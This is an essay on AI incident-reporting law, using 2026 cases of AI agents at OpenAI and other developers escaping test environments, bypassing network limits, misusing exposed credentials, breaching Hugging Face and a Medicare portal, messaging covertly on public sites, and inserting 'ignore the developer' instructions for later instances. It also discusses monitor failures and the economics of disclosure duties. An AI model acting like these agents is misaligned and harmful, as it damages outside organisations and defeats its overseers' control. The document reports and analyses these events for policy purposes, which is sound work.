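Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. Their chronology supports OpenAI's account that the message board started on 8 July and the attack on 11 July, but it does not verify when OpenAI found out. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, although METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions was removed.

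The evidence for the 20 July date therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's report. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped check the report's key findings. Unnamed people familiar with the investigation gave a compatible account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, saying that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had heard of it. Hugging Face would know if OpenAI had asked about the credentials earlier, but not what OpenAI's staff had noticed before they asked.

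OpenAI also learned of the incident in stages, which shows that a developer aware of an incident may still know little about its extent. On 9 July, before the main attack, the AI agents had entered a customer's system running on Modal, a cloud provider. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this on 28 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Two days later, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that the agents had accessed four further accounts on four other services.

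### What OpenAI's staff had seen before the attack

OpenAI's staff had at least three warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an AI agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June, after an alert, responders found that AI agents in ExploitGym were using a shared software store to exchange messages and to get through OpenAI's network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that AI agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses fixed, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The AI agents reached the internet again within about a day.

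OpenAI had received warnings about a risk, but the attack on Hugging Face had not happened yet. A search duty tied to incidents therefore could not have produced a report about the attack in June. To cover the warnings, a law would need a trigger for near misses or a duty to report risk assessments.

When OpenAI learned of the message board depends on whose knowledge counts. The responders had recognised it on 27 June, but OpenAI said that on 5 and 6 July neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI therefore knew about the board before it resumed testing if any employee's knowledge counts, but not if only senior staff's does. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company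 missed some signs and failed to act on others.

One earlier episode affected Hugging Face directly. On 13 and 26 May, AI agents in other OpenAI workloads used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and on 26 May they wrote files to the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time or only during the later investigation. Someone who knew about this in May might have guessed the culprit on 16 July.

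OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors to test whether they would have caught the escape. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the AI agents left their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, so the alert would have come by 10 July. The monitors OpenAI had in July concentrated on its employees' use of models for coding, not on research runs. The replay is good evidence that the records contained enough to reveal the escape, but weaker evidence of how the new monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident, since OpenAI built them after studying this one.

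### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an AI agent from OpenAI researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach for almost eight weeks. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to examine why the government's systems had missed it. OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of past model activity that it began only after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without that attack, OpenAI might not have found the breach.

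Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, dates the discovery to 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The two dates could easily refer to the same moment in different time zones. The review covered "billions" of test and training runs, so the 54 days may reflect the size of the search as much as any reluctance to make it.

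OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, which is harder to excuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI could have sent most of its eventual five-paragraph e-mail in August: that a model had found a way into the portal, which page it had used, and that the review had so far found no sign of access to personal data.

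The e-mail went to a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency, which runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day and first saw the message on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the e-mail, and the public heard on 24 September. A notice to a public body may take as long to pass through it as an engineer's remark takes to reach a head of safety. A disclosure law can shorten this delay by naming the office that receives reports.

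### Other incidents at OpenAI

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published accounts of six further incidents on 16 September and announced a new internal process for reporting them. Not all the incidents involved outsiders, and few would likely meet a legal definition of a critical safety incident. They are useful here because some have both an event date and a discovery date.

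An internal OpenAI model looking for revenue figures used access keys that other people had left exposed online, and one of the keys worked. This happened on 15 May, and OpenAI discovered it ten days later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. On 18 July, an unreleased model added unrelated instructions to its own work summaries, including one telling the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found this on 9 August. The public heard about both incidents on 16 September, 114 days after OpenAI discovered the first and 38 days after it discovered the second.

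Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reported that OpenAI had originally meant to collect such cases and publish them less often. Under the new process, OpenAI will publish reports sooner, even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour. The change supports the view that the wait before September was due to company policy and had little to do with missing facts.

The most disputed case involves DseWiki, a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had been exchanging messages there, about half of them under names that referred to OpenAI. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, so they knew about the activity by then, though perhaps not who was behind it. Outside researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses. They inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents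 down.

That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The runs might have ended for some other reason, and a visit from a company's address does not prove that an employee understood what was on the page. The Supreme Court allowed this sort of circumstantial evidence in *Sulyma*. If the inference is right, OpenAI knew of the activity and said nothing publicly until the researchers published. Otherwise, only outsiders knew, and OpenAI could have learned of the activity by searching its transcripts or hearing from the moderators.

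By September, OpenAI's monitors covered its research runs, and the company was learning of incidents very soon after they happened. On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the run took about two and a half hours, although OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert about it within 30 minutes. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported OpenAI's account of the incident, which the company had published by 25 September.

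When OpenAI looked further, it found similar cases that its monitors had rated too low in severity, Mediafax reported. In some, an AI agent had failed to get the information it sought, and the review wrongly concluded from this that the agent had not reached the outside service. A company can therefore review a flagged case and still not learn what happened.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Much less is known about how the other developers learned of their incidents. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A harmful software package that one model had published ran on 15 systems, so other outsiders might have noticed something. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for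 mandatory national AI safety rules*, reported that Anthropic had since disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Either the July disclosure was incomplete or the fourth incident came later.

The gap of about three to four months between April and 30 July cannot be explained without knowing when Anthropic's staff found the breaches. If they found them in late July, the delay arose because nobody had looked, whereas if they found them in May, it was due to deliberation. It would help to know what prompted Anthropic to look back and how many records it searched, but both remain unclear.

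bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, says that a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's breaches in April unless it means the first case to become public. About Meta, Jose and Thomas say only that it had disclosed, as Anthropic and Google had, that its AI agents had accessed external systems.

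An evaluator's engineers may have seen a breach before the developer did, as in the hypothetical case. OpenAI has said that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a firm that tests the security risks of models, were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A record of what Irregular told each developer, and when, would show whether the developers were slow to look or Irregular was slow to tell them. Those dates are unclear too, so it would be unfair to blame either side for the delay in any such case.

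### What the supervising authorities heard

The best-documented notices came from victims or went to them. Hugging Face told law enforcement about a crime against itself, and OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the owner of a vulnerable website. The AI laws instead require the developer to report to an authority that supervises it, such as the AI Office or Cal OES.

It is unclear which of these incidents, if any, OpenAI reported to the AI Office. The dated table at the end of OpenAI's August report lists no notice to a public authority, but it covers technical events and leaves out most of the company's dealings with outsiders. California keeps incident reports confidential, so a report to Cal OES could exist without the public knowing.

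Reporting deadlines can still be calculated on the assumption that the incidents qualified. The EU Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline would have been 25 July for Hugging Face and 16 August for Medicare. That second date was 25 days before OpenAI e-mailed the Australians and two weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. California allows 15 days, so its deadlines would have been 4 August and 26 August. Both calculations start from when OpenAI actually knew of each incident, so they do not depend on any rule about what it ought to have known.

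More cases are coming. Mediafax reported that OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about AI agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects, and that OpenAI's review would last months. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that the number was above 100 by 3 October, with 50 petabytes of material under review at a cost of $500,000 a day. For each notice, the AI Office could ask when OpenAI learned of the event and when it told someone.

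### Why the reports came late

Disclosure in 2026 was delayed because nobody looked at the records, because someone outside the company knew of the incident and the developer did not, or because the developer knew and deliberated. A duty to search can shorten the time a developer takes to learn of an incident, but it does not affect what the developer does next. For the five cases with reasonably firm dates, the time before disclosure divides as follows.

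| OpenAI incident | From event to knowledge | From knowledge to first disclosure | What a duty to search could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed access key | 10 days | 114 days | At most 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days | At most 54 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day to the victim, 1 day to the public | At most 9 days |
| Work summaries | 22 days | 38 days | At most 22 days |
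| Outside chatbot | About 18 minutes | At most 5 days | Nothing |

The Medicare breach is the incident that best supports a duty to search. Nobody outside OpenAI knew of it, no alert reached the company's staff, and the evidence sat in stored records until a review found it. Even a slow routine, such as examining each month's runs by the end of the next month, would have found it by 31 July. But if OpenAI had then spent another 30 days preparing its account, the Australians would have heard on 30 August, only 11 days earlier than they did. To get word to them much sooner, the law would also need a short deadline that starts when staff learn the facts. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have required a report by 14 August even without a duty to search.

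In the Hugging Face case, a search would have helped mainly by giving OpenAI a chance to stop the attack. An earlier date of knowledge would have made little difference to whether OpenAI reported on time, because it disclosed its part within a day of finding out, well inside any of the statutory deadlines. If OpenAI's staff had seen the escape by 10 July, they could have ended the test before the AI agents reached Hugging Face. If they had looked only on 14 July, they would have been too late to prevent the attack, but could have told Hugging Face who was responsible two days before it announced an attack by an unknown intruder.

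Hugging Face didn't know whose model was involved, so its knowledge would not have started OpenAI's deadline sooner under any rule that requires the developer to be aware of its model's involvement. The German wiki's moderators may have been better able to tell, since many of the accounts had OpenAI in their names. In the wiki case, a channel for outsiders to report suspicious activity would probably have helped more than a search of OpenAI's files, provided that someone at OpenAI read the reports.

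Most of the six incidents published in September are cases of deliberation. For the access key, more than nine-tenths of the delay came after OpenAI had found out. The people who looked into the alerts of 27 June and 5 July also saw what the AI agents were doing inside OpenAI's network, but either judged that the test could continue or thought they had fixed the problem. A better search would not have changed that judgement, though a rule requiring them to tell senior staff might have.

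These intervals probably make developers look quicker to notice incidents than they are. The table includes only incidents that someone had found by October, so it is more likely to miss those that went unnoticed for longer. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because it has searched its records and published the results, while a developer that had not searched would have no delays to report.

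## Does a duty limited to actual knowledge reward not looking?

If a disclosure duty covers only what a developer actually knows, a developer that never searches its records may have nothing to report. American home sellers are in a similar position with lead paint. In 1992, Congress told the federal environmental and housing agencies, EPA and HUD, to write rules requiring sellers to disclose "any known lead-based paint". Sellers must tell buyers about any lead they find by testing, so those who never test have no findings to disclose.

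Economists have studied the incentive not to look since the 1980s, mostly in sales to consumers. They usually compare a duty to disclose with freedom to stay silent, rather than comparing actual knowledge with constructive knowledge. But the duty in their models covers only what the seller has found out, so it resembles a duty limited to actual knowledge.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

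Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, assumed that testing costs nothing and reached a result they called paradoxical: a seller will test its product and disclose the result unless disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, so sellers with anything better to show will show it. When the law compels disclosure and buyers trust sellers to obey, buyers take silence to mean only that the seller has not tested, so a seller can stay ignorant without being suspected of hiding a bad result.

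In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) dropped the assumption that testing is free. In their model, each firm sells a different product whose risk it does not know. It can pay to learn the risk, at a cost that varies between firms, and can prove the result to consumers. Consumers cannot tell whether a silent firm is ignorant or hiding something, but the state can find out at least sometimes, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony.

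A duty to disclose makes learning less valuable to these firms, so fewer of them investigate. A firm that gets bad news can no longer hide it, and a firm that has learned nothing earns more than it would under voluntary disclosure, because consumers no longer suspect it of hiding bad news. Polinsky and Shavell still found that consumers benefit when firms must reveal what they already know, and that voluntary disclosure does better overall only if the extra investigation produces enough good news to outweigh the bad news that firms conceal. AI disclosure laws exist mainly to bring bad news to the authorities, so the weaker incentive to learn is a serious problem for them, while the loss of good news matters little.

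Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) is more favorable to mandatory disclosure. It finds that sellers who may stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, and that requiring them to disclose is socially desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this result assumes the seller knows no more than the buyer before investigating and has all the bargaining power. With that power, a seller can charge for the full value of what it learns, so it investigates whenever the information is worth the cost. The firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model cannot capture all of that value. When demand is linear, a firm under mandatory disclosure gains exactly half of its information's value to society.

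Bar-Gill and Porat kept the assumption about bargaining power but assumed that the seller starts out knowing more than the buyer. In their example, someone who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that water underneath it threatens the foundations. A survey could settle the question and allow repairs. But if sellers must disclose what surveys find, those with the strongest suspicions avoid them so that buyers will take their houses for ordinary ones. A survey would be most useful for these houses. Developers probably resemble this homeowner more than Shavell's seller, because their staff will usually have worked with a model for months before anyone formally assesses its risks.

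Bar-Gill and Porat also considered a duty to disclose only after the parties sign the contract. This gives sellers a stronger incentive to investigate than a duty to disclose before the sale, and still reveals any bad news. A confidential report to a regulator could work similarly, because the authorities would learn of a problem without customers immediately reacting to it.

### A worked example

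Suppose a hazard exists with probability 0.1, and a search costing $0.5 million would certainly find it. Finding the hazard saves the developer $20 million, because the developer can fix it before it damages the business. If the developer has to disclose the hazard, disclosure costs it $30 million in lost customers, investigations and lawsuits. Nobody else will find the hazard if the developer doesn't.

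Without a disclosure duty, searching is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the developer searches, fixes any hazard it finds and says nothing. Under a duty to disclose what it actually knows, searching is worth 0.1 × (20 − 30) − 0.5 = −1.5. Not searching is worth 0, so the developer does not search. The authorities learn nothing in either case, but under the duty any hazard also goes unrepaired.

The rule on wilful blindness does not apply here, because a one-in-ten chance falls well short of the high probability it requires. It does cover some of the worst cases, since deliberately avoiding the search becomes wilful blindness at some level of suspicion. The temptation not to look is much stronger if the developer already thinks the hazard has a probability of 0.6, because searching is then worth −6.5.

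A legislature could instead penalise the failure to search. Suppose the penalty is 10 and a developer that does not search has a 0.2 chance of paying it. Not searching is then worth −2, which is worse than the −1.5 from searching, so the developer searches. Any penalty above 7.5 would be enough.

If the penalty applies only where a hazard existed, the chance of paying it falls to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the penalty must exceed 75 to have the same effect. A constructive knowledge rule has this weakness, because a developer cannot miss a deadline to report an incident that never happened. A separate duty to search avoids it, because that duty applies whether or not a hazard existed.

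| Rule | Value of searching | Value of not looking | Does the developer search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure duty | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Duty to disclose what it actually knows | −1.5 | 0 | No |
| The same duty, with a penalty of 10 for not searching | −1.5 | −2 | Yes |
| The same duty, with a penalty of 10 only where a hazard existed | −1.5 | −0.2 | No |
| The same duty, with a penalty of 80 only where a hazard existed | −1.5 | −1.6 | Yes |
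| The same duty and no penalty, but finding the hazard saves 40 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The tenfold difference between 7.5 and 75 assumes that the authorities are equally likely to catch a developer that did not search whether or not a hazard existed. But a hazard that hurts someone attracts investigators. If they catch such a developer in 80% of the cases where a hazard existed, a penalty above 18.75 is enough. Constructive knowledge therefore works best for incidents with visible victims, and worst for those that nobody outside the company notices.

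The last row of the table shows that the problem disappears if the developer has enough to gain from finding the hazard. With these numbers, the saving must exceed 35, the combined cost of disclosure (30) and the search (5). Avoided lawsuits could raise the saving above that level. Lowering the cost of disclosure could also solve the problem. If telling the authorities cost the developer less than 15, it would search even for a saving of 20.

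### Thin assessments under SB 53

The clearest example of this incentive in the AI laws is the requirement that large developers send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. LawAI, a legal research institute, published recommended amendments to SB 53 alongside its article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. It points out that developers have to summarize only the assessments they choose to conduct, so a developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing its internal use less thoroughly.

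A developer can limit what it learns without skipping the assessment. It could test for two days instead of two months, or test whether a model can disable a monitor when told to but not whether it does so unprompted. Either way, it would have an assessment to summarise. The economics paper *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose how much information a test provides, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. The paper is about sellers trying to impress buyers, but a developer reporting to a regulator has a similar reason to prefer a test that it expects to pass and that reveals little else.

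Requiring tests by law helps only with the tests the law specifies. Polinsky and Shavell cite American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. They observe that if the state could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, it should also require them to disclose it. But regulators know too little about firms' products and costs to regulate information gathering perfectly.

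LawAI's argument is about what SB 53 allows, not what any developer has done. The incentive may also be weaker than in the worked example. A large developer's own framework may commit it to thorough assessments, and disclosure to Cal OES should harm it less than disclosure to the public. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not authorise the state to share the internal-use summaries with other agencies. A developer may still fear a leak, a subpoena or a stricter law, but it would not expect to lose customers immediately.

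LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports covering each category of catastrophic risk. That would stop a developer from leaving out a category, but would not guarantee that the developer investigated any of them well.

### Evidence from chemicals and houses

Economists seem to have modelled the effect of disclosure duties on testing far more often than they have measured it. The best-known evidence that companies choose ignorance is in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997), which draws on a 1984 study by the US National Research Council. The study found no toxicity information for about 80% of 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce. The share was 38% for pesticides and 25% for drugs, both of which manufacturers generally had to test before selling. Manufacturers had tested unregulated chemicals made in large quantities no more often than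 the rest, which suggests that the number of people exposed had little influence on testing.

These figures support a duty to test, but they do not show that a duty to disclose reduces testing, because drugs and pesticides differ from industrial chemicals in many ways besides the law. Wagner also gives a more relevant figure. American manufacturers of new chemicals had to send the government any safety tests they had already done, and only about 17% of their notices contained any information on long-term effects. But testing one chemical for cancer and birth defects cost between $300,000 and $700,000 in 1982 and did little to increase sales, so many manufacturers might have skipped it even if they could have kept the results secret. Measuring the effect of the duty to disclose would require a comparison with similar manufacturers without that duty.

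*Effects of Mandatory Energy Efficiency Disclosure in Housing Markets* does have a comparison group, but it studies a different rule. Home sellers had to give buyers a certified audit of the home's energy efficiency, so they could not avoid disclosure by remaining ignorant. The prices of these homes reflected energy efficiency more closely than those of similar homes nearby, and their owners invested more in saving energy. The study attributes the weaker link between price and efficiency before the rule to ignorance among both buyers and sellers, not to sellers hiding what they knew.

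Companies can also remain ignorant without choosing to. Wagner cites Eads and Reuter, who studied nine companies and found that when several departments design a product together, managers may wrongly assume that someone else has tested its safety. This explanation fits what is known about OpenAI in 2026 better than deliberate avoidance does. No published evidence suggests that it left its research runs poorly monitored to avoid having to report. A duty to search could correct either problem.

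### Why developers look anyway

Liability gives developers a reason to look for risks if victims can prove their claims. Polinsky and Shavell found that under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes however careful it was, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Consumers expect compensation, so news about the risk does not affect what they buy, and the firm has a reason to learn about harm it will have to pay for. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, mandatory disclosure still discourages firms from learning about risks, because firms in their model take exactly the care that courts require and so never have to pay.

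Wagner objects that ignorance can itself prevent liability. Someone who blames a chemical for their cancer must produce research showing that it can cause cancer. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, and if nobody does, the claim fails. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), she argues that many companies have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research on their products.

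Wagner limits the argument in her 1997 article to latent harms, which appear years after exposure and could have several causes. AI incidents are often easier to trace. Hugging Face, for example, found the name of an OpenAI server without OpenAI's help. Liability therefore gives developers a fairly good reason to look for break-ins, but a weaker reason to study slow or diffuse harms, such as a model that makes the code it writes slightly less secure for thousands of customers.

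Reputation works in a similar way, because a developer gains little by not looking if outsiders will expose the hazard anyway. Suppose that in the worked example a hazard the developer missed might still become public, and that the developer would then lose the same 30. Searching is the better choice if the chance of exposure is more than one half. Reputation therefore gives a developer good reason to look for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which the victim noticed within days, and much less reason to look for one like the Medicare breach, which the victim missed.

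Developers also search to protect their own security, as OpenAI did after the alerts of June and July. They have less of this incentive when the damage falls on outsiders. A break-in at a foreign health agency, for example, does not crash the developer's servers.

The best evidence that developers will look without a clear legal duty is OpenAI's review of its past activity. Cross reported that the review cost $500,000 a day, so two days of searching cost as much as SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Each notice to an outside organisation also risked embarrassing the company. But OpenAI was under more pressure to look than a developer that nobody suspects, because the review began only after the Hugging Face attack had become public. By then people had reason to suspect other incidents, and silence would have looked like concealment, as it does to the buyers in Matthews and Postlewaite's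 model when disclosure is voluntary.

### The case for actual knowledge

Supporters of the narrower standard can argue that it gives developers certainty. A developer can usually establish when an employee learned of an incident, but cannot be sure what a court will later decide a reasonable search would have found. Wagner's work shows that this uncertainty can discourage testing. Some American courts excuse a manufacturer whose research met the state of the art, but if a jury decides that the research fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses its defence and the plaintiff can use the results against it.

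This is a good argument against a vague duty to search, but a weaker one against a duty that lists the steps, such as reading every severe alert within two days, because a developer can check whether it has complied. An actual-knowledge standard also gives little certainty to the state, which has to prove who knew what, largely from the developer's own records. Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that the state can sometimes prove this. Where it can't, a developer could also conceal what it knows.

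A stronger objection is that some searches cost more than they are worth. If the hazard in the worked example had a probability of 0.001, a search costing 0.5 would save the developer only 0.02 on average. Even if finding the hazard also spared outsiders a loss of 200, the average benefit would be 0.22, still less than the cost. A duty to read every transcript would probably fail this test for most transcripts, but a duty to make a reasonable search could pass it if courts take the cost of searching and the likely harm into account.

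Judges and regulators would also judge the search after something had gone wrong, when the one flag that mattered among thousands seems obvious. Hindsight can therefore lead them to penalise careful developers, which is unfair and weakens the incentive to search. In the worked example, a penalty of 10 for failing to search makes not looking worth −2. If the authorities also wrongly penalise one careful developer in twenty, searching is worth −2 as well, and the developer gains nothing by being careful. Hindsight is a particular problem for a rule of constructive knowledge because the rule applies only where there was something to find. Judging developers by whether they followed a sensible procedure reduces the problem, particularly if the authorities also inspect developers that have had no incident.

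The remaining worry is that developers would report too much and bury the serious cases. A developer that fears a penalty for not knowing what its alerts showed could forward all of them unread. If one alert in a thousand mattered, the developer would only have passed its backlog to Cal OES. This is a real danger if the law penalises only late reports. A separate duty to read the alerts would reduce it, because forwarding them unread would not satisfy that duty, and New York's threshold of a reasonable belief would exclude most of what the developer found on reading them.

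The few cases known so far suggest that too little is being reported. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to LawAI, and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. It did not report that in May its AI agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the EU's duty covers. If so, a duty to search would not have produced a report about RubyGems unless the law also made clear that such an incident counts.

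## How does British insurance law define a reasonable search?

A legislature that wanted AI developers to search for incidents could borrow wording from the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*. The Act requires a business buying insurance to disclose both what it knows and what it ought to know, and defines the two separately. Insurers and AI regulators both need such a rule because a business knows far more about its own risks than they do.

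A 1906 statute already covered what a policyholder ought to know "in the ordinary course of business", but lawyers disagreed about whether this required policyholders to make enquiries or only banned wilful blindness, and about how to judge any enquiries. The 1997 edition of a leading textbook on marine insurance judged enquiries by how the business actually ran, since companies buy insurance partly to cover their own carelessness. The 2008 edition favoured the standard of a prudent business.

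When the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission announced a consultation in 2012, they asked whether a vast international organisation could reasonably be expected to know everything that every employee knew (WiredGov, *Reforming the duty of disclosure in business insurance*). Their *Insurance Contract Law* (2014) reports that 34 of the 41 respondents on this point wanted legislation to clarify it. One large company had already negotiated a contract that treated it as knowing only what its insurance department knew.

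### What the business must disclose

Section 3 of the Act requires a business to give the insurer a "fair presentation" of the risk before the contract begins. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know or, failing that, enough to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask further questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about whether to offer cover and on what terms.

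A similar fallback would suit early reports of AI incidents. OpenAI's preliminary findings on the Medicare breach, for example, would have been enough to prompt questions from the Australian government. A developer might also use the fallback to disclose a gap in its search, such as a month of alerts that nobody had read. But the fallback helps only if the recipient has the staff and expertise to follow up.

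The presentation must also be reasonably clear and accessible. The Law Commissions use the term "data dumping" for giving an insurer a mass of undigested information. A clarity requirement would prohibit a developer from doing the same thing by forwarding all its unread alerts to Cal OES.

### Whose knowledge counts

Under section 4(3), a company "knows only" what its senior management or the people responsible for its insurance know. Senior managers are those who play significant roles in deciding how to manage or organise the company's activities. The people responsible for its insurance are those who take part in buying it. They may be quite junior and may work for an outside broker.

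According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, the word "only" replaces the judge-made rules on attribution. An insurer therefore cannot use an argument like the one in *Bank of New England* to add other employees' knowledge to the insured's.

The Law Commissions kept the list of people whose knowledge counts as the company's short because a company cannot control all its staff, and because a duty to search would cover what everyone else knows. They deliberately left out regional and middle managers, and expected the search to reach compliance officers too. A developer's head of safety might therefore not count as senior management. But an AI law based on this model could also list the people responsible for preparing incident reports, just as the Act lists those who buy the insurance.

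Whether a person is on the list matters most when that person hides something. The company still knows a material fact that a director conceals, but if an ordinary employee conceals it, the company ought to know it only if a reasonable search should have revealed it. Suppose the engineer in the hypothetical case had set up the faulty test herself, and so kept quiet about what she heard on day 20. If any employee's knowledge counted, the developer would still know on day 20. Under the Act's approach, the developer might not be taken to know until someone found the flag or the transcript.

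### What a search should reveal

Under section 4(6), a company ought to know any fact that a reasonable search "should reasonably" have uncovered. The search covers the information available to the company, which can look for it by asking people or in any other way.

The Act does not list the steps of a reasonable search. The Law Commissions expected them to depend on the size, nature and complexity of the business, so a firm with five employees would search differently from one with five thousand. They expected the search to include computer records and suggested that a large company might consult all managers above a certain level. They also hoped that insurers and large customers would agree on the search in advance, using protocols drafted by the industry.

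The explanatory notes describe two older cases that are likely to guide the courts. In *Australia & New Zealand Bank v Colonial & Eagle Wharves* (1960), enquiries would have revealed the information only if an employee had admitted his own negligence. According to the notes, this suggests that a search may not be expected to produce such a confession. But they cite *Proudfoot v Montefiore* (1867) for the view that the knowledge of an "agent to know", someone with a duty to pass the relevant information to their employer or principal, may well count. An on-call responder at a developer, whose job includes reporting incidents, resembles an agent to know more closely than a researcher who happens to notice something odd.

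The limit on confessions would protect developers less than it protects most businesses, because software records much of what happens. An employee who ignored an alert may never admit it, but the alert is still in the log. The limit would matter more for unrecorded judgements, such as a decision that a strange result was harmless.

A search may also fail because a model has tampered with the records. The Law Commissions did not want companies to be taken to know information that "could not reasonably have been discovered", and gave fraud as one reason it might stay hidden. By the same reasoning, a developer would not be taken to know what a model had concealed from a competent search.

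### When information is available

Section 4(7) extends the search to information held by "any other person", such as the company's agent or someone else whom the policy covers. Those are only examples, so the limit is that the information must be "available" to the company. According to the explanatory notes, a search may extend to outsiders where that would be reasonable and the information is available. A search might therefore leave out a supplier's records that are available but would take far too much work to read in full, or an e-mail that would be quick to read but that its owner refuses to share.

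Neither the Act nor the notes define "available", and the Law Commissions treated it as a question of fact in each case. The word could cover only information the company has a legal right to obtain, or also information the holder would probably provide if asked. The Law Commissions thought a company should sometimes ask its lawyers, technical advisers and suppliers. This favours the broader meaning, since customers often have no right to see a supplier's files. The narrower meaning would also let a company reduce what it ought to know by signing contracts that gave it no access to information.

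Under the broader meaning, the name of the OpenAI server that Hugging Face found in July 2026 was available to OpenAI as soon as Hugging Face had it and would have shared it if asked. Whether OpenAI should reasonably have asked for it on 17 July is a separate question.

Under section 4(4), a company is not taken to know confidential information that its broker acquired through a business relationship with someone unconnected with the policy. Without this exception, the information could count as the company's knowledge, because the knowledge of a broker who arranges its policy is attributed to it. Brokers may act for hundreds or thousands of clients. An evaluator that tests the models of several rival developers would need similar protection. The exception applies to attributed knowledge and does not mention the search, but a search by one client would rarely reveal another client's secrets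 anyway.

The Act sets a lower standard for the insurer's own knowledge. Under section 5, an insurer ought to know something only if an employee or agent knew it and should have passed it on to the people deciding whether to insure the risk, or if the insurer holds the information and those people can readily get it. The insurer does not have to search outside its own organisation.

The table applies both standards to the hypothetical case, assuming that the head of safety is one of the people whose knowledge counts directly.

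| Information | Policyholder's standard (section 4) | Insurer's standard (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the head of safety knows | Known | Known |
| What the developer's engineer heard on day 20 | Ought to know, if reasonable enquiries should have brought it out | Ought to know, if she should have passed it on |
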